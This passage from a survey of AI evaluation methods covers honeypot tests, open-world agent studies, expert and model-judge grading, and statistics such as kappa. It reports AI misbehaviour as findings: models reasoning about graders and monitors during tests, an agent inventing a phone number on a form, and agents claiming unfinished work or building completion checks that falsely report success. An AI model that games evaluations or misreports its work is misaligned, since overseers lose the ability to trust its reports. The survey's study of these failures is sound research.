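The two problems often have a common source, though. The features that make a behaviour easy to mark, such as a second flag or a task that can't be done, are rare in real work. OpenAI found that when Astra reasoned about how it was being graded in the honeypot test, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible. The evaluator needs that difficulty to tempt the model, but it also makes the model suspicious. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Sol metagamed,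 or reasoned about graders and monitors, in nearly every honeypot run, and that OpenAI doesn't report how often Sol behaved well in those runs. Without that figure, it is harder to tell how much of the difference between the two models reflects their values rather than their guesses about the test.

Replaying real tasks reduces evaluation awareness but doesn't eliminate it. In OpenAI's replay of coding sessions, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the perfect honeypot score, but the filter misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning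 reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

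## Long open-ended projects reviewed by experts

An evaluator can give an agent one long, messy job and have people study how it went, instead of looking for tasks that a program can mark. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this an *open-world evaluation* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). They describe it by five dimensions. The table applies these to a typical agent benchmark and to their first study, in which an agent published an iPhone app.

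| Dimension | Typical agent benchmark | The app study |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed-off test environment | Apple's real App Store |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours | A process that often takes days |
| Number of tasks | Hundreds | One |
| Human intervention | None after the setup | Allowed for incidental obstacles |
| Method of evaluation | One score from an automatic grader | Close reading of what the agent did |

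An evaluation doesn't need all five features to count as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's livestream of Claude playing Pokémon because it was a single long task that people watched closely, even though the game was cut off from the outside world. The office tasks in GDPval resemble an open-world evaluation when experts grade the results, but they resemble an ordinary benchmark when a language model does the grading.

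### Average performance and the best case

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do. Scores can be too high because benchmarks are tidier than real work and resemble the tasks developers train on. The pressure to score well can also make a model less useful. For example, always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions, but a doctor needs to know when an answer is uncertain.

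Benchmarks can understate ability because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it can use a service. A person could step in to clear such obstacles in one run, but not in hundreds. Large benchmarks of long projects would also be expensive. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler, so a benchmark of 500 such tasks would cost about $10 million per model.

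A benchmark estimates a system's *average performance*, or how often it succeeds. An open-world evaluation usually estimates the *best case*, or what the system can do with a generous budget and help with incidental obstacles. The best case is a useful early warning, since tasks that are expensive and difficult for an agent today may soon be routine.

A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could have produced it. A failure is also ambiguous, because the agent might have succeeded with a larger budget or better software around the model.

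### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Many benchmarks test whether agents can write code, but few test the paperwork of releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore chose a simple app and asked an agent to build it, obtain security certificates, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and standing instructions).

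The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later without substantive objections, so the study couldn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, it handed the checks to subagents unprompted and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. The $25 matters more to Apple, because anyone flooding the App Store with apps could check far less often. Kapoor and colleagues warned the company four weeks before they published.

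People intervened five times. Apple's rules or technical faults made four interventions unavoidable. For example, OpenClaw crashed once, and Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on some security prompts. The fifth was avoidable because the agent had already received the login details it couldn't find, and it recovered once someone prompted it.

The agent passed the study's main criterion because Apple published the app. The pass didn't reveal that the agent had invented a phone number when Apple's form required one, choosing a number reserved for use in fiction. This appeared in its logs, the record of its actions, screenshots and written reasoning. The agent could have asked for a number, as it did about the login details. However, the researchers had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have encouraged it to invent one.

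Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshots contain obvious formatting errors. The approval process therefore missed flaws, as a thin set of unit tests can.

### Authors grade an agent's answer to their own question

Open-ended research often lacks the clear end point that publishing an app has. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the main question of a finished but unpublished paper and writes its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then grade it as they would a conference submission.

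Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't have seen the answer in training and can't find it online. The graders have also spent months on the question, whereas ordinary conference reviewers often know less about the subject and frequently disagree with each other.

The study, published in August 2026, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a chatbot's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was about an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate but stay silent when the data have changed harmlessly.

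Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for the processors that run AI experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The authors of both original papers rejected the results:

| Authors' grade | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
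| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 coauthors who made predictions on this point had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early approaches, and produced a few minor results that interested the authors.

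### Five ways the research went wrong

The logs showed that the agents started with reasonable ideas but wrote poor papers because they had little sense of how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The alarm agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed this paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

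Criticism didn't improve the agents' ideas. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The agents also failed to backtrack. The alarm agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than 100 hours left. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

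Both agents managed their resources badly, spending less than half their model credits. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its reviewer rejected the paper again. They also drifted from their instructions as the days passed. Both papers exceeded a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The task may explain part of this behaviour. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative result.

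The agents usually dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the reviewers praised their openness about limitations. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. Overselling, which Greenblatt often found in hard-to-check software work, was not the main problem in these projects.

### Other models and newer ones

To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, something the first agent had mostly avoided doing. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way from the first agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

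Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models. The closest thing to a follow-up so far is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good one must meet. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, attempted all 15. GPT-6 Astra then graded the 135 submissions against the conditions.

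None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the ones on integrity, for example because the paper didn't match its code or described work that the agent hadn't done. Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Opus 5.5 on four. The other six models never passed it.

The zero partly reflects a strict standard, since a paper had to meet every condition. If a paper had a 95% chance of meeting each of 30 independent conditions, it would meet all of them only 21% of the time. More submissions also lacked adequate files or records (128) than missed the scientific targets (83). When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, Astra met the standard on four papers and Opus 5.5 on three. That suggests newer models are getting closer, although another grader needs to confirm Astra's lead because Astra graded its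 own work.

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 it recognised a shortfall but wrote it up instead of fixing it. Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments off its schedule, then built a completion check from the same schedule. The check reported that all 41 experiments were finished.

These failures resemble those in the shadow evaluations, but a vague goal can't explain them, because the agents knew every condition in advance. Agents may therefore fail at research partly because the work is long and demands careful checking, even when they know what success requires. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between benchmark scores and research performance to open-endedness.

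The two studies' findings differ more on honesty. In Lee and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 claimed work it hadn't done in nine of its 15 papers, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by the same model. Lee and colleagues counted any false claim of completed work, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusions more compelling. Kirgis and colleagues had also told their main agents to double-check what subagents reported.

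*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in five papers by autonomous research agents. Two AI reviewers gave the papers fairly high marks for correctness but lower ones for novelty and clarity. This is weaker evidence than the shadow evaluations, because experts on the questions didn't grade the papers.

### How much two graded papers can establish

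Two rejections provide little evidence about a success rate. Before the study, 12 coauthors gave a median estimate of 30% for the agent's chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. An agent with that chance would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. However, the scores were far below the threshold and the same faults recurred in the logs, which together are stronger evidence that these agents were well short of the standard than the two rejections alone.

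The comparison also lacks a human baseline. METR needed one to interpret its maintainers' verdicts, because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches. Nobody gave a team of researchers the alarm question, six days and the same budget. The grades show that the agents didn't produce a conference-quality paper, but we can't tell from them whether people would have done better under the same limits.

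The reviewers were coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, a view that the results support. They invite other experts to judge the released material, but they are withholding the alarm agent's paper and detailed logs until the original paper is public, so for now outsiders can fully check only one of the two cases.

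Reading logs requires a lot of judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on it, and they may still have missed things. A long project's logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and readers may more readily notice the failures they expect.

Readers who agree on what happened may still disagree about why. Some of the study's coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. The cause matters for predicting progress, since a scaffold that forced an agent to start over might fix the lock-in but probably not the lack of creativity.

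Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news report, reports an outside expert's view that a stricter scaffold could solve some of the problems. The evidence on this is mixed. A bug in OpenClaw forced the alarm agent to restart its session 14 times, losing context each time, but the personality agent restarted only five times and did about as badly. Claude Fable 5 tried to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs, with little success. Turning on the model's extended reasoning led to better literature reviews and much clearer writing than in the pilots.

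Open-world evaluations are also poor at ranking models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. Comparing models over time is even harder. The personality paper is now public, so a newer model with web access could look up the answer. Testing that model fairly would require a new question, which might be easier or harder than the old one.

### Running a new study

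Kapoor and colleagues recommend defining the ability in question, documenting interventions, analysing and releasing logs, monitoring the agent live, doing dry runs and reporting costs. Combined with the lessons of the shadow evaluations, this gives the following procedure:

1. **Say what the study measures and what a success would show.** The $20,000 C compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the code it produced was less efficient than a standard compiler's with optimisation turned off. Some people saw months of expert work done in days, and others saw a poor compiler. Both were right, because the project tested whether agents could sustain long work and not whether the result was fit for use.
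2. **Choose the task and budget with people who know the field.** For research, the answer should be unpublished. The team should also write down its predictions and disclose its views before the first run.
3. **Do dry runs.** Problems with accounts, permissions or instructions can otherwise look like failures of the model. Setting up the app study took about eight hours of staff time and $50.
4. **Decide what help people may give, and record every instance with the reason.** In one earlier experiment, two agents tried to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both cheated when working alone, but one succeeded with human guidance, so a report that left out the guidance would have been badly misleading.
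5. **Watch the agent while it works.** Agents in AI Village, a long-running public experiment, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A second model could flag such actions before they do harm, and might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.
6. **Have experts grade the result.** To reduce bias, the evaluator can mix in work that people did under the same limits and hide who produced what. At least some graders should have no part in designing the study.
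7. **Read the logs and publish them.** Several people should read them, including someone who expects a different result. Kapoor and Narayanan want such "adversarial collaborators" on the core team of their future evaluations.
8. **Report every run, including the failures, and what it cost.** The report should break costs down by activity and, if there are enough runs, give the success rate at each budget.

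## Grading by experts, rubrics and language models

A research team can spend a hundred hours reading the logs of a few long projects, but it can't read the logs of twenty models on hundreds of tasks. Larger studies of open-ended work need a way to grade every output without an answer key. Evaluators mostly use experts who compare outputs side by side, rubrics that someone checks one criterion at a time, or language models in place of the experts.

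### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

In OpenAI's *GDPval*, experts judge whether a model's work is better than a professional's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, as digital. The 44 chosen occupations, which include social workers, film editors and real estate brokers, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

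Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, the audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing where five musicians stand and which microphones and monitors each needs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks. Experts from each task's occupation receive the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they rank. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison takes more than an hour on average, so grading one model could take one person a year of full-time work, or less if graders rank several models at once.

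Of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its work as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. In later results, the best model reached about 74%.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

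### What a win rate leaves out

The 47.6% and 74% figures count ties as successes. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also gives a rate for wins alone, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 40% of comparisons, prefer the professional's in 40%, and call the rest ties. The model is as good as the professional, but it wins 40% of the comparisons and wins or ties 60%. A model that wins or ties only 50% is therefore worse than the professional if any of the comparisons are ties. Counting each tie as half a win would give equal work a score of 50%.

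Neither rate measures how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine a sample of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

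Reviewing and redoing a model's work also uses up most of the time the model saves. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review its work, which wasn't good enough 61% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would then redo the whole task. On that assumption, trying GPT-5 once first makes the job only 1.12 times as fast as doing it all by hand.

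GDPval doesn't need an answer key and includes work that is hard to check automatically, but OpenAI still selected tasks with unusually clear goals. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

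When Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, it instead judged them by its standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met it, not even the two named in the title, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two results are compatible because a model can often match a professional on a well-specified task and still do work that an employer wouldn't accept from its own staff.

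### How votes become a ranking

Graders can also compare models directly with each other, and a statistical model then turns their votes into a ranking. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of comparisons, and B beats C in 75%. Each result implies a strength difference of about 1.1, so A's strength exceeds C's by about 2.2, and the formula predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points.

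The formula gives each AI model a single strength score. If model A writes better legal memos and model B makes better spreadsheets, which one ranks higher depends on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator includes. It is also possible that A usually beats B, B usually beats a third model C, and C usually beats A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

Votes from a weak judge can still produce a good ranking of models. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks with known answers, removing the options from the multiple-choice questions. They had a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, choose between pairs of answers without the answer key. On four of the benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were ranked in the wrong order. The judge itself scored 4.9% on the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. Its choices still put 80% of model pairs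 in the right order, compared with 62% when it marked each answer separately as right or wrong.

A judge that only slightly favours better answers can rank models well because the ranking combines thousands of votes. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best model is any good, since one model comes first even if they all fail the task.

Remeli and Hardt could test their rankings only because all five benchmarks had answer keys, and they do not settle whether the method works on open-ended tasks. Research on judges therefore has the same selection bias as research on the models they grade.

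### Points for a medical answer

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a grader marks one by one. HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, uses rubrics to grade replies in 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and the grader marks it as met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

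*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests summaries of clinical evidence, gives an explicit formula for combining such points:

Score = max(0, points for desirable criteria met − points for penalties met) / total points for desirable criteria

The table applies this formula to an invented example. A woman writes that her father has had chest pain for an hour and asks whether he should lie down.

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
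|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call emergency services now | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists other warning signs of a heart attack | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Says he should not drive himself | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Says it is safe to wait until morning | −8 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −2 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 8/17 = 47% | 7/17 = 41% |

The second reply leaves out the advice that could save the man's life, but it scores only six points lower because it makes up most of the loss on smaller criteria. Averages over many conversations can also hide such failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year. But it also reports that their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average and that they remained unreliable in emergencies. In FrontierCode, a patch that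 fails any blocker scores zero, so it cannot make up the loss on other criteria.

The wording and number of criteria also affect the score. A prompt in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) requires criteria to be binary, specific to the conversation, limited to one thing each and independent of one another. "Accurate and complete" covers two things, so a grader has no correct mark for a reply that is accurate but incomplete. If two criteria reward the same sentence, they aren't independent, and the reply earns double points for it.

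In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians settled on 30 criteria per case. In a pilot, shorter lists missed essential content and longer ones gave too much weight to minor details. *EvidenceAgentBench* catches faulty criteria by submitting an empty answer, for which the judge must mark every criterion as not met.

### What a rubric can't reward

With a rubric, experts use their judgement to set the criteria instead of judging each reply. Once physicians have written the criteria, a grader can apply them to any number of replies, much as a program reuses the labels in ImageNet. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, describes this as turning an open question into checkable conditions during the test, so that meeting them is only a "local pass".

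Jing gives the example of a historical report in which every citation is real and every fact checks out, but the main causal claim repeats another historian's. The author hasn't tested the claim against contrary evidence or explained why it applies to this case. The report could meet every criterion about facts, sources and structure without offering an interpretation of its own. A rubric could include a criterion for originality, but the grader would again need an expert's judgement to mark it.

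Criteria that leave less room for judgement are easier to apply consistently. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), narrow criteria written for a particular case gave fairly consistent results across repeated consultations. Broad ratings varied more. The least reliable included ratings of how clearly the doctor or AI system explained things and whether the patient's concerns were addressed.

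An evaluator who keeps only the reliable criteria would therefore remove some of the qualities that patients care about most. This repeats the bias toward checkable tasks within an open-ended task, because the evaluator selects only its checkable parts.

Language models often apply rubrics because grading a large set of replies requires so many separate marks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. GPT-4.1 gave the 41,180 marks this required in separate requests. The study also checked GPT-4.1 against 60,896 grades from physicians. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, in line with the 0.709 that HealthBench's developers had reported.

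However, those physicians had graded only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. In the study of AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. The check therefore provides little direct evidence about most of the marks that GPT-4.1 gave.

### Length, position and family resemblance

A *model judge*, which is a model used to grade another model's output, may respond to features that have little to do with quality. Even with a rubric, a longer reply can score higher because it is more likely to mention something on the rubric. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, therefore adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

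Remeli and Hardt added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for pairwise votes to correct for the number of words, headings, lists and bold passages in an answer, and for whether it came from the judge's own model family. The corrections barely changed the rankings, even though in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to rely on something other than correctness.

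The judges relied partly on repetition, which occurs when a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats part of it. In Remeli and Hardt's experiment on 500 pairs, OpenAI's o3 chose answer A 65% of the time. Adding repetition to answer A lowered this to 29%, and adding it to answer B instead raised it to 81%. The effect disappeared when only one of the answers was right. Weaker models repeated themselves more, so this superficial preference made the ranking more accurate. It would stop helping if developers fixed the repetition without improving the answers.

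The starting figure of 65% might also reflect a preference for one position. If the order were random, a judge that ignored it would choose each position about half the time. An evaluator can test for a position preference by showing every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If two models are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 65% of the time, a model whose answers always came first would win 65% of the comparisons. Averaging the results from both orders gives the correct 50%.

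OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval, which is based on GPT-5, shows signs of bias toward OpenAI models. When it graded other companies' models, it agreed with experts almost as well as experts agreed with each other, but it agreed less well when it graded strong OpenAI models.

These biases probably matter more on open-ended work. Remeli and Hardt ranked models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, and a judge can often recognise a right answer. When quality is a matter of degree, style may decide more votes. In Yin and colleagues' training experiment, for instance, the size of the chat-trained model's lead depended heavily on the judge. Remeli and Hardt also didn't test models that developers had trained to win such comparisons, and that training could make a small bias much larger.

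### GDPval without the professionals

OpenAI recommends expert grading for GDPval and doesn't consider its automatic grader a full substitute. The grader can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, in some cases because it has no internet access or can run only Python.

Most recent scores nevertheless come from model judges. In the version run by Artificial Analysis, called GDPval-AA, a judge from a panel of three leading models compares work by two AI models without knowing which produced which. Using several judges makes the ranking less dependent on any one model's preferences, but it doesn't remove preferences that all three share. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more prone to such correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

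Unlike OpenAI's percentage, which measures how often a model matches a professional, an Elo rating shows only how a model compares with other models. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a June 2026 version set its scale so that professionals' work scored about 1,000. The current version instead fixes one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these models among its leaders:

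| Model | Elo | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |

The first three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and a 36-point lead, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, means winning only about 55%.

No OpenAI model appears among the 15 highest entries, although GPT-6 Astra was only one point behind Opus 5.5 on the company's broader Intelligence Index in late October. Anthropic's models may produce better office documents. But the judges may also give presentation more weight than employers do, and presentation was Claude's main strength and GPT-5's main weakness when human experts graded GDPval in 2025. An expert review of a few hundred of the same comparisons could help distinguish these explanations.

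Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from the Intelligence Index on October 27. It still reports the scores separately.

### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts. Suppose a model judge and a group of experts both grade 200 outputs:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 110 | 34 | 144 |
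| Judge fails | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

They agree on 160 outputs, or 80%. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. The judge passes 72% and the experts pass 58%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.72 × 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42, or about 54%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

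Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57. Zero means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a weak model loses 90% of its comparisons with professionals, two graders who each chose at random, picking the professional 90% of the time, would agree on 82% of the comparisons. This helps explain why both the experts and the automatic grader agreed most about the weakest models in GDPval.

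Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts and 66% between experts and the automatic grader, without correcting for chance. They score a model's win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measure agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. They consider the usual chance-corrected statistics less suitable for such ordered scores, although weighted versions of kappa can handle them. If both kinds of grader gave 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, chance agreement would be 52%, and kappa would be about 0.39 between experts and 0.29 between experts and the automatic grader. On these assumptions, agreement beyond chance is about a quarter lower with the automatic grader than between experts.

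Detailed criteria can raise agreement considerably. In *RubricsTree* (2026), which grades AI health assistants, structured rubrics raised kappa between the automated evaluator and clinicians from 0.43 to 0.79. Agreement was perfect for questions about a user's health data but only 0.66 for explanations, which again leave more room for judgement.

Kappa does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The judge in the table is too lenient. By the experts' standard, it wrongly passed 34 outputs and wrongly failed six. If it had made 20 errors of each kind, kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.59, but the judge's pass rate would have matched the experts' exactly. An evaluator who needs the average score should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

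### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Agreement can be low even when no one has made a mistake. For instance, a frank reply to the first-time novelist with the weak manuscript could reasonably pass or fail a criterion that requires sensitivity to the user's feelings, so a judge has no single correct verdict to match.

When some replies could reasonably pass or fail, forcing everyone to choose one verdict can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 60 of 100 replies have a clear verdict and the other 40 could go either way, and the experts happen to pass all 40. Judge A gets every clear case right but fails the 40 unclear ones, so it agrees with the experts 60% of the time. Judge B gets 15 clear cases wrong but passes the unclear ones, so it agrees 85% of the time. Judge B scores much higher, even though only judge A's verdicts are all defensible.

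Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. A language-model judge then loses credit only for verdicts outside that set. Across 11 rating tasks, the judges that scored best when raters had to pick one verdict performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings.

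The fuller ratings also show how much the model's pass rate depends on how readers interpret the criterion. If 30 of the 60 clear replies pass and 30 fail, the rate is anywhere from 30% to 70%. More raters won't narrow that range. The evaluator can report the range, or rewrite the criterion to allow only one interpretation. Rewriting gives a more precise score but answers a narrower question.

Expert graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, and their disagreements probably came from both mistakes and differing priorities. Some experts may have missed a calculation error that others noticed, and some may have weighed accuracy against layout differently. The percentage alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement careful discussion would resolve.

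### Correcting a judge with a sample of expert grades

Even a biased judge can be useful if experts grade a random sample of the same outputs. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*. It takes the judge's average over all the outputs and corrects it by the average difference between the experts and the judge on the sample:

Estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (experts' pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

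Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs, and the 200 outputs in the table above are a random sample of them. On that sample the judge passes 72% and the experts 58%, so the judge is 14 points too lenient. The estimated expert pass rate for all 10,000 outputs is 70% + (58% − 72%) = 56%.

The precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagree in 40 of 200 cases, the standard error is about 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the experts' grades alone. The judge's 10,000 verdicts add only about as much precision as 64 more expert grades, but a model's verdicts are far cheaper than an expert's time.

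A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If it disagreed with the experts on 80 of the 200 outputs and was still 14 points too lenient overall, the standard error would rise to about 4.4 points, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it. A refinement avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

Estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

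A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the experts. In the example with 40 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 56.7% and a standard error of 2.8 points.

The sample has to be random, unlike the one in Kawano and colleagues' experiment with rejected replies. The evaluator also shouldn't adjust the judge's instructions to fit the same 200 grades, because the judge would then agree with the experts more on the sample than on the other outputs. Each model needs its own sample, because a judge that is 14 points too lenient with one company's model may be 5 points too lenient with another's, and applying the same correction to both would distort the comparison.

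The method corrects the judge's grades toward the experts' grades, so it can't correct the experts' own errors. Suppose the experts wrongly pass 10 of every 100 outputs because they share a mistaken belief, as physicists once did about the aether. The true pass rate is then 46%, but the 95% interval around the estimate runs from 50% to 62%. Grading more outputs would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. If the judge has learned the same mistaken belief from its training data, its kappa with the experts will be high and the correction small, so the usual checks would not reveal the error.

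## Testing answers when nobody knows the right one

If the experts share a mistake, an evaluator who grades by their verdicts gets a precise score against the wrong standard. To notice the mistake, the evaluator needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a good answer. Such evidence can come from contradictions between a model's own answers, or from how much one model's answers help predict another's. An evaluator can also test a grading method on questions that somebody can settle, or break a hard judgement into parts that a weaker judge can check.

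### Forecasts that cannot all be right

Suppose the manager with the three-page proposal asks a model for three probabilities, each in a fresh conversation. The model gives the project a 0.6 chance of producing a working method (A). If it does, the model sees a 0.5 chance that other teams will adopt the method (B). It also gives a 0.4 chance that both will happen. But the rules of probability require:

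P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

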